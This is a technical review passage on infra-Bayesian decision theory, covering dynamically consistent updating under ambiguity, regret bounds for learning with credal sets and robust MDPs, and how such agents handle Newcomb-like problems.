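Other economists allowed any set and changed the update. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, worked with preferences between actions. As Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, their method gives every action the same payoff h in the branch that did not occur, then compares the actions using the agent's original preferences. Each choice of h gives a different update rule.

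Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize, so that the agent is disappointed by whatever it observes. In Ellsberg's urn, this makes the agent consider only the mixture with no yellow balls, because that mixture is the most likely to produce the announcement. Black then has a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3. Statisticians call this principle maximum likelihood. The agent keeps to its plan if yellow pays $1, the best prize. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red but switches to black after the announcement. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* proves, for a closely related class of preferences, that the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler justified in this way is not, in general, the best one to adopt in advance.

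When Appel and Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, they listed the consistent update among its main innovations. Kosoy later wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained the correct rule. The paper used preferences instead of measures and constants, but Kosoy considered the result equivalent. In Kosoy's view, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it combines sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory.

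The equivalence holds if h is the payoff the agent's own plan would have earned in the other branch. The supplemented action then has the same value as the infra-Bayesian pair before rescaling, and rescaling doesn't affect the agent's choice. The equivalence does not hold for the best-prize rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured.

Mark Machina and David Schmeidler published a closer precedent in 1992, a rule that does set h to the plan's payoff. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, object that an agent who fits a model before updating by this rule may not fit it afterwards. This happens in the 50-cent example, where maximin over a credal set cannot reproduce the updated preferences. Economists want to use the same model before and after an observation. Appel and Kosoy's infradistributions allow this, because applying the rule to one always gives another,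 unless payoffs after the observation cannot affect the worst-case expectation.

Hanany and Klibanoff solved the problem differently in 2007, with rules that keep the agent's beliefs as a credal set. The agent applies Bayes' rule only to distributions under which the planned action has a high enough expected value. If yellow pays $1, the agent planned to bet on black, so it can keep the urns with at least as many black balls as red ones. After "not yellow", the probability of black ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, and black remains the better bet. If yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps the urns with at least as many red balls as black ones, and red remains the better bet.

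| Update rule | Bet if yellow pays $1 | Bet if yellow pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | Black | Red |
| Separate updating | Red | Red |
| Maximum likelihood | Black | Black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black | Red |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | Black | Red |

An agent that always updates to equal chances of red and black is willing to make either bet, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that it can abandon both plans when a hedge is added. In Ellsberg's urn, the hedge could be an option that pays 60 cents whether the ball is red or black. Adding it doesn't change either plan, because its guarantee in advance is lower than that of the planned bet: 60 cents against 67 for black if yellow pays $1, and 20 cents against 33 for red if yellow pays nothing. But after updating to equal chances, the agent values red and black at 50 cents each, so it takes the hedge in both cases. To keep to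 its plans, it must give black a probability of at least 0.6 if yellow pays $1, and red at least 0.6 if yellow pays nothing.

Hanany and Klibanoff's update rules also preserve less of the agent's original ranking of options than the infra-Bayesian update does. Under their rules, the planned action is still among the best available options after the update, but the agent may reverse its ranking of the others. They prove that no rule can preserve the full ranking and still leave every maximin agent with a credal set. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the full ranking because it allows beliefs that are not credal sets.

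### Is consistency worth its price?

Consistency protects a guarantee but doesn't necessarily improve the result. Suppose the agent plays 900 rounds of the version where yellow pays $1, and the ball goes back into the urn after each draw. Sticking to black wins about 600 times whatever the mixture. Switching to red wins about 300 times if the urn has no yellow balls and every time if it has no black ones. Switching does better whenever more than a third of the balls are yellow. A designer who values the worst case should still choose the consistent rule, because it gives the best guarantee from the start.

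Pires defends separate updating by arguing that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution until it is sure that the distribution is wrong. Pires also shows that separate updating satisfies a weaker form of coherence. For example, after "not yellow", a bet on red is worth 33 cents under separate updating. If yellow also paid 33 cents, the whole bet would be worth 33 cents in advance, so the two valuations agree. They can differ when yellow pays a different amount.

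Under the usual definition of dynamic consistency, an agent whose attitude to ambiguity is not neutral has to give up either consistency or consequentialism. Hill (2020) argues that this definition formalizes dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better one removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment on whether people give up consistency or consequentialism. The data rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. The study sorts subjects who do not follow expected utility into resolute ones, who keep to their plans; naive ones, who don't foresee that they will change their plans; and sophisticated ones, who foresee the change and allow for it.

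For a machine, staying consistent mostly takes extra information and computation. A Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without knowing its goals, but an infra-Bayesian agent can't, because the constants depend on payoffs. If it is told "not yellow" without knowing what yellow would have paid, it cannot complete the update. Aryal and colleagues therefore had to define a return for whole histories of actions and observations, where reinforcement learning usually needs only a reward for each step.

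The agent also has to know what it would have done in the branches that did not occur, and what this would have earned under each distribution in the set. In a long problem, working this out may take most of the computation needed for the full plan, and an agent that already has the full plan can follow it. Storing the updated set is easier. Aryal and colleagues note that the update moves the set's corners without creating new ones, so if an agent tracks only the corners, its list doesn't grow.

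Some readers of Appel and Kosoy's original articles doubted that the agent's earlier self deserves so much authority. In an example from those articles, someone flips a fair coin and the agent sees the result before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, the agent earns 1 for naming the result and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

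Always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. A reader modified the example by raising the payoff for saying "heads" after heads in the second world from 0 to 0.1. The best plan is still to say "tails" every time. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 and saying "tails" may earn nothing, so the reader saw no reason to follow the plan.

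Kosoy answered that the same complaint applies to Bayes' rule, since one can also ask why present beliefs should follow from an earlier, subjective prior. Theorists state guarantees for learning algorithms from the point of view of the prior, so a designer who wants these guarantees should keep the algorithm consistent with it. Kosoy accepted that an earlier self may have reason to trust a later one more than itself, for example when the later self has finished a computation. Hanany and Klibanoff similarly defend consistent rules as the ones a person would choose when adopting a rule in advance. This argument is especially strong for machines, because a designer usually chooses the update rule before the machine observes anything.

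Another reader questioned whether agents with limited computing power need full consistency. In the strongest arguments for it, an opponent exploits an agent's reversals by leading it through a series of bad trades back to where it began. But an agent that keeps meeting new situations and changing its model may never return to the same position. The reader suggested that, because consistency takes computation, an agent should maintain it only where someone could exploit its absence.

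Kosoy saw no reason to relax the requirement in a theory that already satisfied it, but agreed that practical algorithms might use simpler updates. Kosoy suspects a rule that forgets everything except the current state would lose little if the agent can always get from any state to any other. Economists have studied partial consistency too. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, the agent starts with one benchmark distribution. After an observation, it replaces that distribution with another from a set of plausible ones, staying as consistent as possible.

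Someone suggested to Kosoy that, without a good update rule, infra-Bayesianism could not have obtained its guarantees for worlds too complex to compute. Kosoy doubted this and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. The update rule had required beliefs more general than credal sets, but the early learning results pointed towards beliefs even more restricted than credal sets.

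## Learning which constraints the world obeys

The agent in a robust MDP plans with a fixed ambiguity set, however much it observes. An agent with a prior over several credal sets can do better if it can learn from experience which of them describe the world. How hard this is to learn depends on where the agent's data come from.

In most work on robust reinforcement learning, the training data come from a simulator whose dynamics are the centre of the uncertainty set, a ball of known radius. These dynamics stay fixed during training, so the learner only has to estimate them and solve the robust problem for the ball around them.

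An infra-Bayesian learner has to find the true credal sets while nature is already choosing from them. Observations can rule out a credal set, but they can't show that nature would ever use all of a set, or that it will keep to the part it has used so far. If a lever has paid out on 70 percent of 10,000 pulls, its chance of paying was almost certainly at least one half on some of those pulls, but it may still fall to 20 percent tomorrow.

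### Regret against a guarantee

Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with an agent that knows a true hypothesis and plays it safe. The maximin value of a hypothesis is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. For a true hypothesis M, the regret after T rounds is:

regret = T × (maximin value of M) − (expected total reward)

An algorithm's regret is its largest shortfall from the guaranteed reward over all the strategies that M allows nature. If this regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least the guarantee.

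This applies to every true hypothesis in the class. If a lever pays $1 with probability at least 0.7 in every round, then "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.7" are both true. A learner with both in its class has to average at least 70 cents a round in the long run. A richer class therefore sets a higher benchmark when the environment is favorable.

Research on learning against an opponent often uses a higher benchmark, the total reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that this benchmark is out of reach when a hidden opponent influences the transitions. Their proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock and restarts after each episode of H steps. The agent must make the right binary choice at every step to earn the high reward. The correct sequence is the same in every episode, but the opponent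 randomizes the transitions so that the agent learns nothing about it from the states along the way.

With 20 steps there are about a million codes, and the agent can test only one per episode. The best policy in hindsight enters the right code every time. Any learner's regret against that policy after K episodes is at least proportional to the smaller of √(2^H × K) and K, so the learner makes no real progress for roughly the first million episodes. The maximin benchmark is much lower, because no policy can guarantee a high reward against an opponent that could change the code in every episode.

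Another option is to keep the hindsight benchmark and limit the opponent. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) achieves regret of order √T + C, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are and the learner doesn't need to know it. The bound is good if the transitions rarely deviate from a fixed pattern, but if the deviations never stop, C grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes useless.

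### Imprecise bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and only its observations carry over from one round to the next. Kosoy studied a version of this problem in the 2024 thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the results in 2025. In this version, each arm has an unknown credal set over outcomes instead of an unknown distribution.

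One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. A residential area has one road to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average total number of leisure trips is constant, and so is the average number of trips on the crossing road. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on how the lights are set. Each hypothesis specifies values for these two unknown averages, and its credal set contains every distribution of trips with those averages.

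The city wants to minimize the total time drivers wait at red lights. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g seconds, a driver waits r²/(2(r + g)) seconds on average. Suppose the city chooses among three settings, and drivers make 100 trips a day.

| Lights | Worst wait, 90 leisure and 10 crossing trips | Worst wait, 95 leisure and 5 crossing trips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds of green for every road | 550 seconds | 525 seconds |
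| 60 seconds of green for both leisure roads, 20 for the crossing road | 675 seconds | 462.5 seconds |
| The same, but only at the beach road's junction | 725 seconds | 612.5 seconds |

With 90 leisure trips, favouring the beach road gives the shortest total wait of the three settings, 500 seconds, when everyone goes to the beach, but the longest when everyone goes to the cinema. The setting with the best guarantee depends only on the two averages, so the city can learn which setting that is without learning to predict where people will go.

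Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It repeats the arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially, discards those that fit the average badly, and picks again. As long as the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the average reward is at least roughly that hypothesis's maximin value, which is at least as high as the true hypothesis's. If the outcomes don't fit, the learner gains information, and Kosoy proves that this can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining error is small.

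The resulting regret against the maximin value grows as √N over N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. This is the usual rate for ordinary bandits. The regret grows only logarithmically if the hypotheses are far enough apart. One sufficient condition is that every arm whose guaranteed reward is below the best guarantee earns clearly less than that best guarantee, even in the most favorable case.

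These results require hypotheses in the form of equations, such as "the average number of leisure trips is 90". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of problems where the agent picks a direction in D-dimensional space and each hypothesis, in the limit, is a single inequality on the average outcome. Almost any direction can lead to the worst possible outcome, and only directions near the right one guarantee something better. Regret over N rounds then grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9. At that rate, the average regret per round falls by only about a fifth each time the number of rounds increases tenfold.

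### Deciding what to try

Appel and Kosoy replace the special algorithm for linear equations with a method for arbitrary classes of credal-set hypotheses. It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how hard a class of ordinary probabilistic models is to learn. The learner estimates the outcome distribution for each action. It then chooses a probability distribution over actions that either earns nearly as much as every plausible hypothesis would guarantee or produces evidence against the hypotheses that would guarantee more.

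With credal sets, the learner needs a suitable measure of how far a hypothesis is from the estimate. Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided distance. For two sets of distributions Ψ and Φ and an ordinary distance D:

D(Ψ → Φ) = maximum over μ in Ψ of the minimum over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ. For a coin, suppose distance is the difference in the probability of heads. The distance from 0.5 to the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is zero, because a coin with a bias of 0.5 never produces evidence against that interval. The distance from the interval to 0.5 is 0.2, because the interval includes 0.3, and flips of a coin with that bias would eventually refute a fixed bias of 0.5. An ordinary symmetric distance would penalize a hypothesis for leaving some probabilities unspecified.

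A case with two levers shows how the coefficient sets the amount of exploration. The learner estimates that the left lever pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.5. Hypothesis L is that the left lever pays with probability at least 0.7, and hypothesis R is that the right lever pays with probability at least 0.9. Each hypothesis leaves the other lever's probability unrestricted. Pulling the left lever every time matches the guarantee under L but falls 20 cents short of the guarantee under R, and never tests R.

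Let q be the probability of pulling the right lever. The expected reward under the estimate is 0.7 − 0.2q, so the shortfall is 0.2q under L and 0.2 + 0.2q under R. Appel and Kosoy measure evidence by the squared Hellinger distance, which for discrete distributions μ and ν is one minus the sum of √(μ(o)ν(o)) over the outcomes o. The distance between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.106, so a lottery produces an average of 0.106q of evidence against R per round.

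Their "fuzzy" coefficient is defined using weights on the hypotheses. The weights must sum to at most one, and the weighted evidence must be at most ε², so a hypothesis that the lottery tests well can receive only a small weight. The coefficient is the largest weighted shortfall that these limits allow, under the lottery that makes it smallest. When ε = 0.1, that lottery pulls the right lever 31 percent of the time and the coefficient is 0.123. When ε = 0.01, both numbers are a tenth as large.

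The algorithm sets ε² to the estimator's total error bound divided by T. Its regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for overestimated rewards and for the small chance that the error bound fails. The coefficient here is proportional to ε, so if the error bound grows at most logarithmically, the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

### A market of hypotheses

The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market, an idea Appel and Kosoy take partly from work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning about undecided mathematical statements. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth. The algorithm sets the odds for every action, each bettor bets towards the nearest distribution in its credal set, and the outcome settles the bets. A bettor whose set contains the odds doesn't bet.

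Suppose two bettors with equal wealth disagree about a coin. One's credal set puts the probability of heads between 0.8 and 1, and the other's between 0 and 0.2. The algorithm sets the odds as close as possible to both sets, weighted by wealth, which gives 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the rules multiply the first bettor's wealth by 1.316 and the second's by 0.684. They now hold 66 and 34 percent of the total, so the algorithm sets the next odds on heads at 0.60.

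The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the odds kept straying from the credal set of a true hypothesis, the bettor for that hypothesis would reliably profit until it held more than all the money, which is impossible. This limits the estimator's total error. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is at least a 99.9 percent probability that the sum of the squared one-sided distances to any true hypothesis is at most 14.5, however many rounds the learner plays. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

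Accuracy in this sense doesn't prevent wishful thinking. Suppose the coin always lands heads and the agent earns $1 for tails. The odds on heads can settle near 0.8, where they satisfy the true hypothesis, and the agent will keep expecting 20 cents and earning nothing. The market also includes a pessimist, who profits whenever the reward is lower than the odds imply. The pessimist's bets push the odds above 0.8. The total error on the reward can still grow, but only in proportion to √T.

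The theory also shows that no algorithm achieves regret of order T^p, for any p below 1, on a class whose coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. But the upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, a coefficient proportional to √ε gives an upper bound of order T^(3/4) and a lower bound of order T^(1/2), ignoring the effect of estimation. For Kosoy's imprecise bandits, the general method improves the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear, which matches the classical result for linear bandits.

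### Learning in environments with states

In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor had already studied how to learn while nature is acting. In their setting, as Appel and Kosoy describe it, each state-action pair has either one fixed distribution or a set of distributions that the learner knows in advance. The learner can discover where nature interferes, but the designer still has to specify how much it can interfere.

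In 2020, Tian and colleagues dropped the assumption of a known uncertainty set. They studied games in which the learner observes states and rewards but not its opponent's actions. Their learner keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value and gives extra weight to recent experience, because the opponent may change its behaviour. It runs efficiently and doesn't need an uncertainty ball, a simulator or a list of the opponent's possible actions. Its regret against the maximin value grows in proportion to K^(2/3) over K episodes.

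This result applies to robust MDPs whose credal sets have finitely many corners. An opponent's action can be a list of responses, one for each action the agent might take, so the opponent in effect moves second, as nature does in a state-action rectangular problem. This can give the opponent very many actions, but the bound doesn't depend on their number. The result holds provided that nature's choice within an episode depends only on the current step, state and action, whereas Appel and Kosoy allow nature to use the whole history.

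Appel and Kosoy improve the rate to √K by treating a policy for a whole episode as a single action. Learning the full credal sets would be too hard, so their algorithm replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that keeps only what the guarantee requires. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action and a minimum for that action's expected reward plus the value of the next state. It doesn't constrain what happens after any other action. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the simpler one, and low regret against the simpler one implies low regret against the original.

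Appel and Kosoy's bound is H√(S³AK) for S states and A actions, against H²(SAK²)^(1/3) for Tian and colleagues, both up to constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that an episode is worth about 1, while Tian and colleagues allow up to 1 per step. On a common scale, both bounds contain the same power of H, and Appel and Kosoy's is lower only when K, the number of episodes, exceeds S⁷A. With 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 400 trillion for 100. Comparing the formulas without rescaling would wrongly put the threshold at 40 episodes when S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10.

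Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, explain why the older approach doesn't achieve √K regret. Methods like that of Tian and colleagues estimate the value of each state separately, and these estimates lag when the opponent changes strategy. Suppose the learner's loss from a state is 0 for 990,000 rounds and 1 in each of the next 10,000. A running average ends at only 0.01, so the estimates used at earlier steps add up to a loss of about 50 over those last 10,000 rounds, instead of 10,000. Giving old rounds less weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. For a method of this kind from earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues prove that even the best compromise has regret of about K^(2/3) in the worst case.

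They developed their own algorithm with help from OpenAI's GPT-6. It keeps a large collection of guesses, each of which assigns a value to every state. Across episodes, it learns which guesses to rely on, and it blends the associated policies differently in each state. The table compares the three bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step, S states at each step, four actions and ten steps per episode, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

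| | Tian and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | H²(SAK²)^(1/3) | H²√(S³AK) | H^(5/2) × S√(AK) |
| Episodes until the bound is below the maximum possible loss, S = 10 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| The same, S = 100 | 400,000 | 400 million | 40 million |
| Episodes until the bound is below that of Tian and colleagues, S = 10 | n/a | 40 million | 40 million |
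| The same, S = 100 | n/a | 400 trillion | 400 billion |
| Efficient algorithm | Yes | No | No |

At one episode a minute, 40 million episodes take 76 years. These are worst-case bounds, and an algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but for problems of moderate size the 2020 method has the better guarantee over any realistic period. It is also the only one of the three that a computer can run at scale. For ten steps with ten states each and 40 million episodes, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues could have a collection of up to 10^860 guesses. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √K rate. Efficient methods with that rate exist for learners who can see their opponent's actions, but an agent in the physical world cannot see nature's choices.

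The bounds also use different benchmarks. Suppose an agent earns a point each time it correctly guesses which side of a coin is up. If nature may turn the coin after the guess, as in Appel and Kosoy's model, the agent cannot guarantee any points. If both must choose at the same time, as in the other two papers, the agent can guarantee an average of half a point per round by guessing at random. An agent that always guesses wrong has no regret relative to the first guarantee and a regret of half a point per round relative to the second. Liu and colleagues therefore point out that Appel and Kosoy's bound does not carry over to their games.

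Liu and colleagues also use a benchmark that is higher when the opponent is weak. It is the value the learner could have guaranteed against the behaviour the opponent actually showed in each state. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark equals the reward of the best policy in hindsight. An infra-Bayesian learner gets a comparable benefit only if its hypothesis class includes a narrower hypothesis that is true.

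### Fear that fades with a good fit

A known ball is also unnecessary if the learner can adjust its caution to how well its models have predicted so far. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an economic agent with a set of probabilistic models and a prior over them. The agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule but worries that none of the models is right. It scores an action by:

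posterior average over models q of the minimum over p of (E_p[utility] + KL(p‖q) / concern)

This is the KL-penalty rule from DRO, applied around each model. When concern is low, the rule heavily penalizes departures from the model, and the agent behaves like a Bayesian. Concern is the gap between the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting model and under the best alternative in a broader set of distributions, averaged per observation and divided by a constant c.

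In one of Lanzani's examples, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The agent has two models, which give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. A Bayesian agent becomes convinced that the 0.4 model is right, because it is closer to the truth in KL divergence. The agent then bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 a round on average.

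Lanzani's agent also comes to favour the model with 0.4, but its average log-likelihood gap stays near 0.081. If c is below 0.2, the concern exceeds 0.405, which is high enough to give a bet on tails a negative value, so the agent doesn't bet. If the models had included 0.6, the gap would have fallen to zero and the agent would have learned to bet on heads.

Lanzani proves that this rule can keep the agent's long-run average payoff close to what it could secure against every possible outcome, while letting it do almost as well as if it knew the truth when its models are nearly right. Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding lack one of these two properties in some decision problems. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. This excludes bandit problems, where an impatient agent may never try the action that would correct its beliefs. The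 result also doesn't guarantee that one value of c works for every problem, so the designer still has to decide how much caution a given misfit justifies.

In this theory, a misspecified agent that judges its models too harshly can settle only on an action that maximin would choose over every distribution the models don't rule out entirely. An agent that judges its models too leniently can settle only on actions a Bayesian might choose. An agent that strikes a balance between the two may never settle. Lanzani uses this balanced agent to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank's models predict well under a cautious policy, so the bank grows confident and tries a more aggressive one. The models then fail, and the bank returns to a cautious policy.

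Lanzani's agent assumes that the true distribution of outcomes depends only on its current action and never changes, which limits the kinds of error it can detect. An agent predicting the coin whose runs of heads and tails double in length may already have a model for every plausible fixed bias. No other fixed bias would then fit the data better, so the log-likelihood gap would be zero. The agent would have no concern about its models, even though its predictions would fail at the start of every new run.

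## Environments that predict the agent, and an implemented infra-Bayesian agent

In a robust MDP, nature responds to the agent's actions. Drivers, customers and other software agents may also respond to what they expect the agent to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a company that tests a self-driving car by choosing at random each day whether it drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and the careful days go well. The company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Once other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they start cutting the cars off, so trips take much longer than in the test and some of the safety benefit disappears.

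A standard robust MDP can't represent this change because it attaches its ambiguity sets to states and actions. In that model, braking for another car has the same set of possible results whether the agent always brakes or does so one time in ten. A designer can widen the set to include both polite and pushy drivers, but the model still won't represent that the agent's policy determines which kind it meets.

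### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that isolates this dependence, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor called Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

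Agents who take one box leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take both leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, still recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Plain maximin also recommends taking both. If nature may choose Omega's prediction freely, the worst case is an empty opaque box, and then taking one box yields $0 while taking both yields $1,000.

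Kosoy's remedy, the "Nirvana trick", still lets nature choose the prediction but assumes that a wrong prediction gives the agent infinite utility. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the agent's experience can't refute this assumption, because Omega is never wrong. Nature minimizes the agent's utility, so it never picks a prediction that the agent will falsify.

| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case | Worst case if wrong predictions have infinite value |
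|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Any value above $1,000 for a wrong prediction leads to the same choice, so the value doesn't have to be infinite. An agent that assumed the best case would also take one box if a wrong prediction had a value of minus infinity. The agent takes one box because its model rules out wrong predictions, and maximin is only one way to enforce this.

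Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can also handle the simplest form of the problem, where the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The designer then only has to record each action's average payoff. This fails if the payoff depends on the agent's action probabilities, or on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

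### From infinite utility to contradiction

Kosoy introduced the infinite utility as an ad hoc device and later found a more natural interpretation. If the theory allows empty credal sets, a transition with an empty set represents an event that is impossible under the hypothesis. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, since no member can lower it, so the infinite utility follows from the definitions.

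*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which Gelb published in December 2025, turns this reading into a general method for problems with losses between 0 and 1. A hidden state records Omega's predicted policy and the observations so far. Nature picks the predicted policy at the start of each episode. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine the next observation. If the agent deviates, the transition has zero total weight. The missing weight adds nothing to the expected loss, so nature, which maximizes that loss, gains nothing from a wrong prediction.

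The recipe also covers counterfactual mugging, where Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. On Gelb's scale, the loss is 0 for winning $10,000, 0.99 for no change and 1 for losing $100.

If an agent pays and nature predicts this correctly, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If nature instead predicts a refusal, heads leads to a contradiction and its half of the weight disappears. Tails has a loss of 0.99, so the total is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the correct prediction is the worst case. An agent that refuses has a worst-case loss of 0.99. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, and earns an average of $4,950 a round. Agents that use causal decision theory refuse, as do agents that use evidential decision theory, which judges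 an action by what it would be evidence for.

Evidential decision theory does take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it goes wrong in another of Gelb's examples, XOR blackmail. An agent's house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter if there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or if there are termites and the agent will refuse. Paying is evidence that the house is free of termites, so evidential decision theory pays, even though paying doesn't remove any termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, and agents that refuse lose $10,000 on average, while agents that pay lose $10,990.

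### Predictions that are never tested

The recipe fails on a form of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. The best policy is to leave it, which earns $1,000,000. But in the recipe's model, nature can choose the false prediction that the agent would take both boxes. The large box is then empty, and because the agent never sees it full, it can't contradict the prediction. This is the worst case for every policy, and the agent can gain at most $1,000 in it. The model therefore gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 when the large box is full, and an agent that would take both boxes gets only $1,000 from the real Omega.

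The recipe works if Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose Omega leaves the large box empty only if it predicts that the agent would then take both boxes. An agent that plans to take only the large box when it is empty would falsify that prediction, so nature can't show it an empty box. The agent finds the large box full, takes both boxes and earns $1,001,000.

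Appel and Kosoy call the condition that separates the two versions pseudocausality. Roughly, the environment must not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Gelb's article states a theorem that, for problems satisfying this condition, as the discount factor approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the model converges to the lowest loss in the real problem, and policies that are optimal in the model become optimal in reality. Kosoy thinks pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard for which decision problems are fair, but is not sure.

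Adding a little noise fixes this failure. Suppose Omega fills the large box 1 percent of the time even when it predicts that the agent would take both. An agent that leaves the $1,000 then has a 1 percent chance per round of exposing the false prediction. The prediction's weight falls to 99 percent of its original value after one round, 37 percent after 100 and less than 1 percent after 500. Over enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the best policy in the model too.

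The agent can also supply the noise by sometimes acting at random, as many learning algorithms already do to explore. This works only if the agent's model lets the same random event disturb both its action and the filling of the box. Another repair gives impossible events an infinitesimal probability, which complicates the mathematics considerably. Kosoy called both repairs "a little hacky".

Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, which recommends the best policy in all these examples. Its advantage over functional decision theory is that it can run as code in a learning agent. But the agent learns to take one box only if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis about Omega, and the recipe for such hypotheses takes a lot of computation because every state contains a complete policy. With five decisions, two actions and two possible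 observations after each decision, the agent might have to act in any of 31 situations, which gives more than two billion policies.

### What ordinary learners converge to

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, Omega fills that box with probability p. With Newcomb's original amounts, taking one box earns $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more. So whatever p is, the learner shifts towards taking both, and its average earnings fall towards $1,000.

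Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The Bellman equation also fails, because the best policy is to take one box and earn $1,000,000, but under that policy taking both boxes would earn $1,001,000.

In the problem Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities it predicts the agent will choose, so the best policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner takes its currently favoured action except for a shrinking share of random exploration. It never settles, because it can't mix the cities equally and that is the only ratifiable policy. Softmax learners, which choose actions with higher estimated values more often, can do better. In a version where the best policy is to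 choose one city with probability 2/3, they reliably found that policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

The difficulty comes from assigning values to actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners instead assign values to whole policies and converge to the best policy they consider.

### Performative prediction and its robust versions

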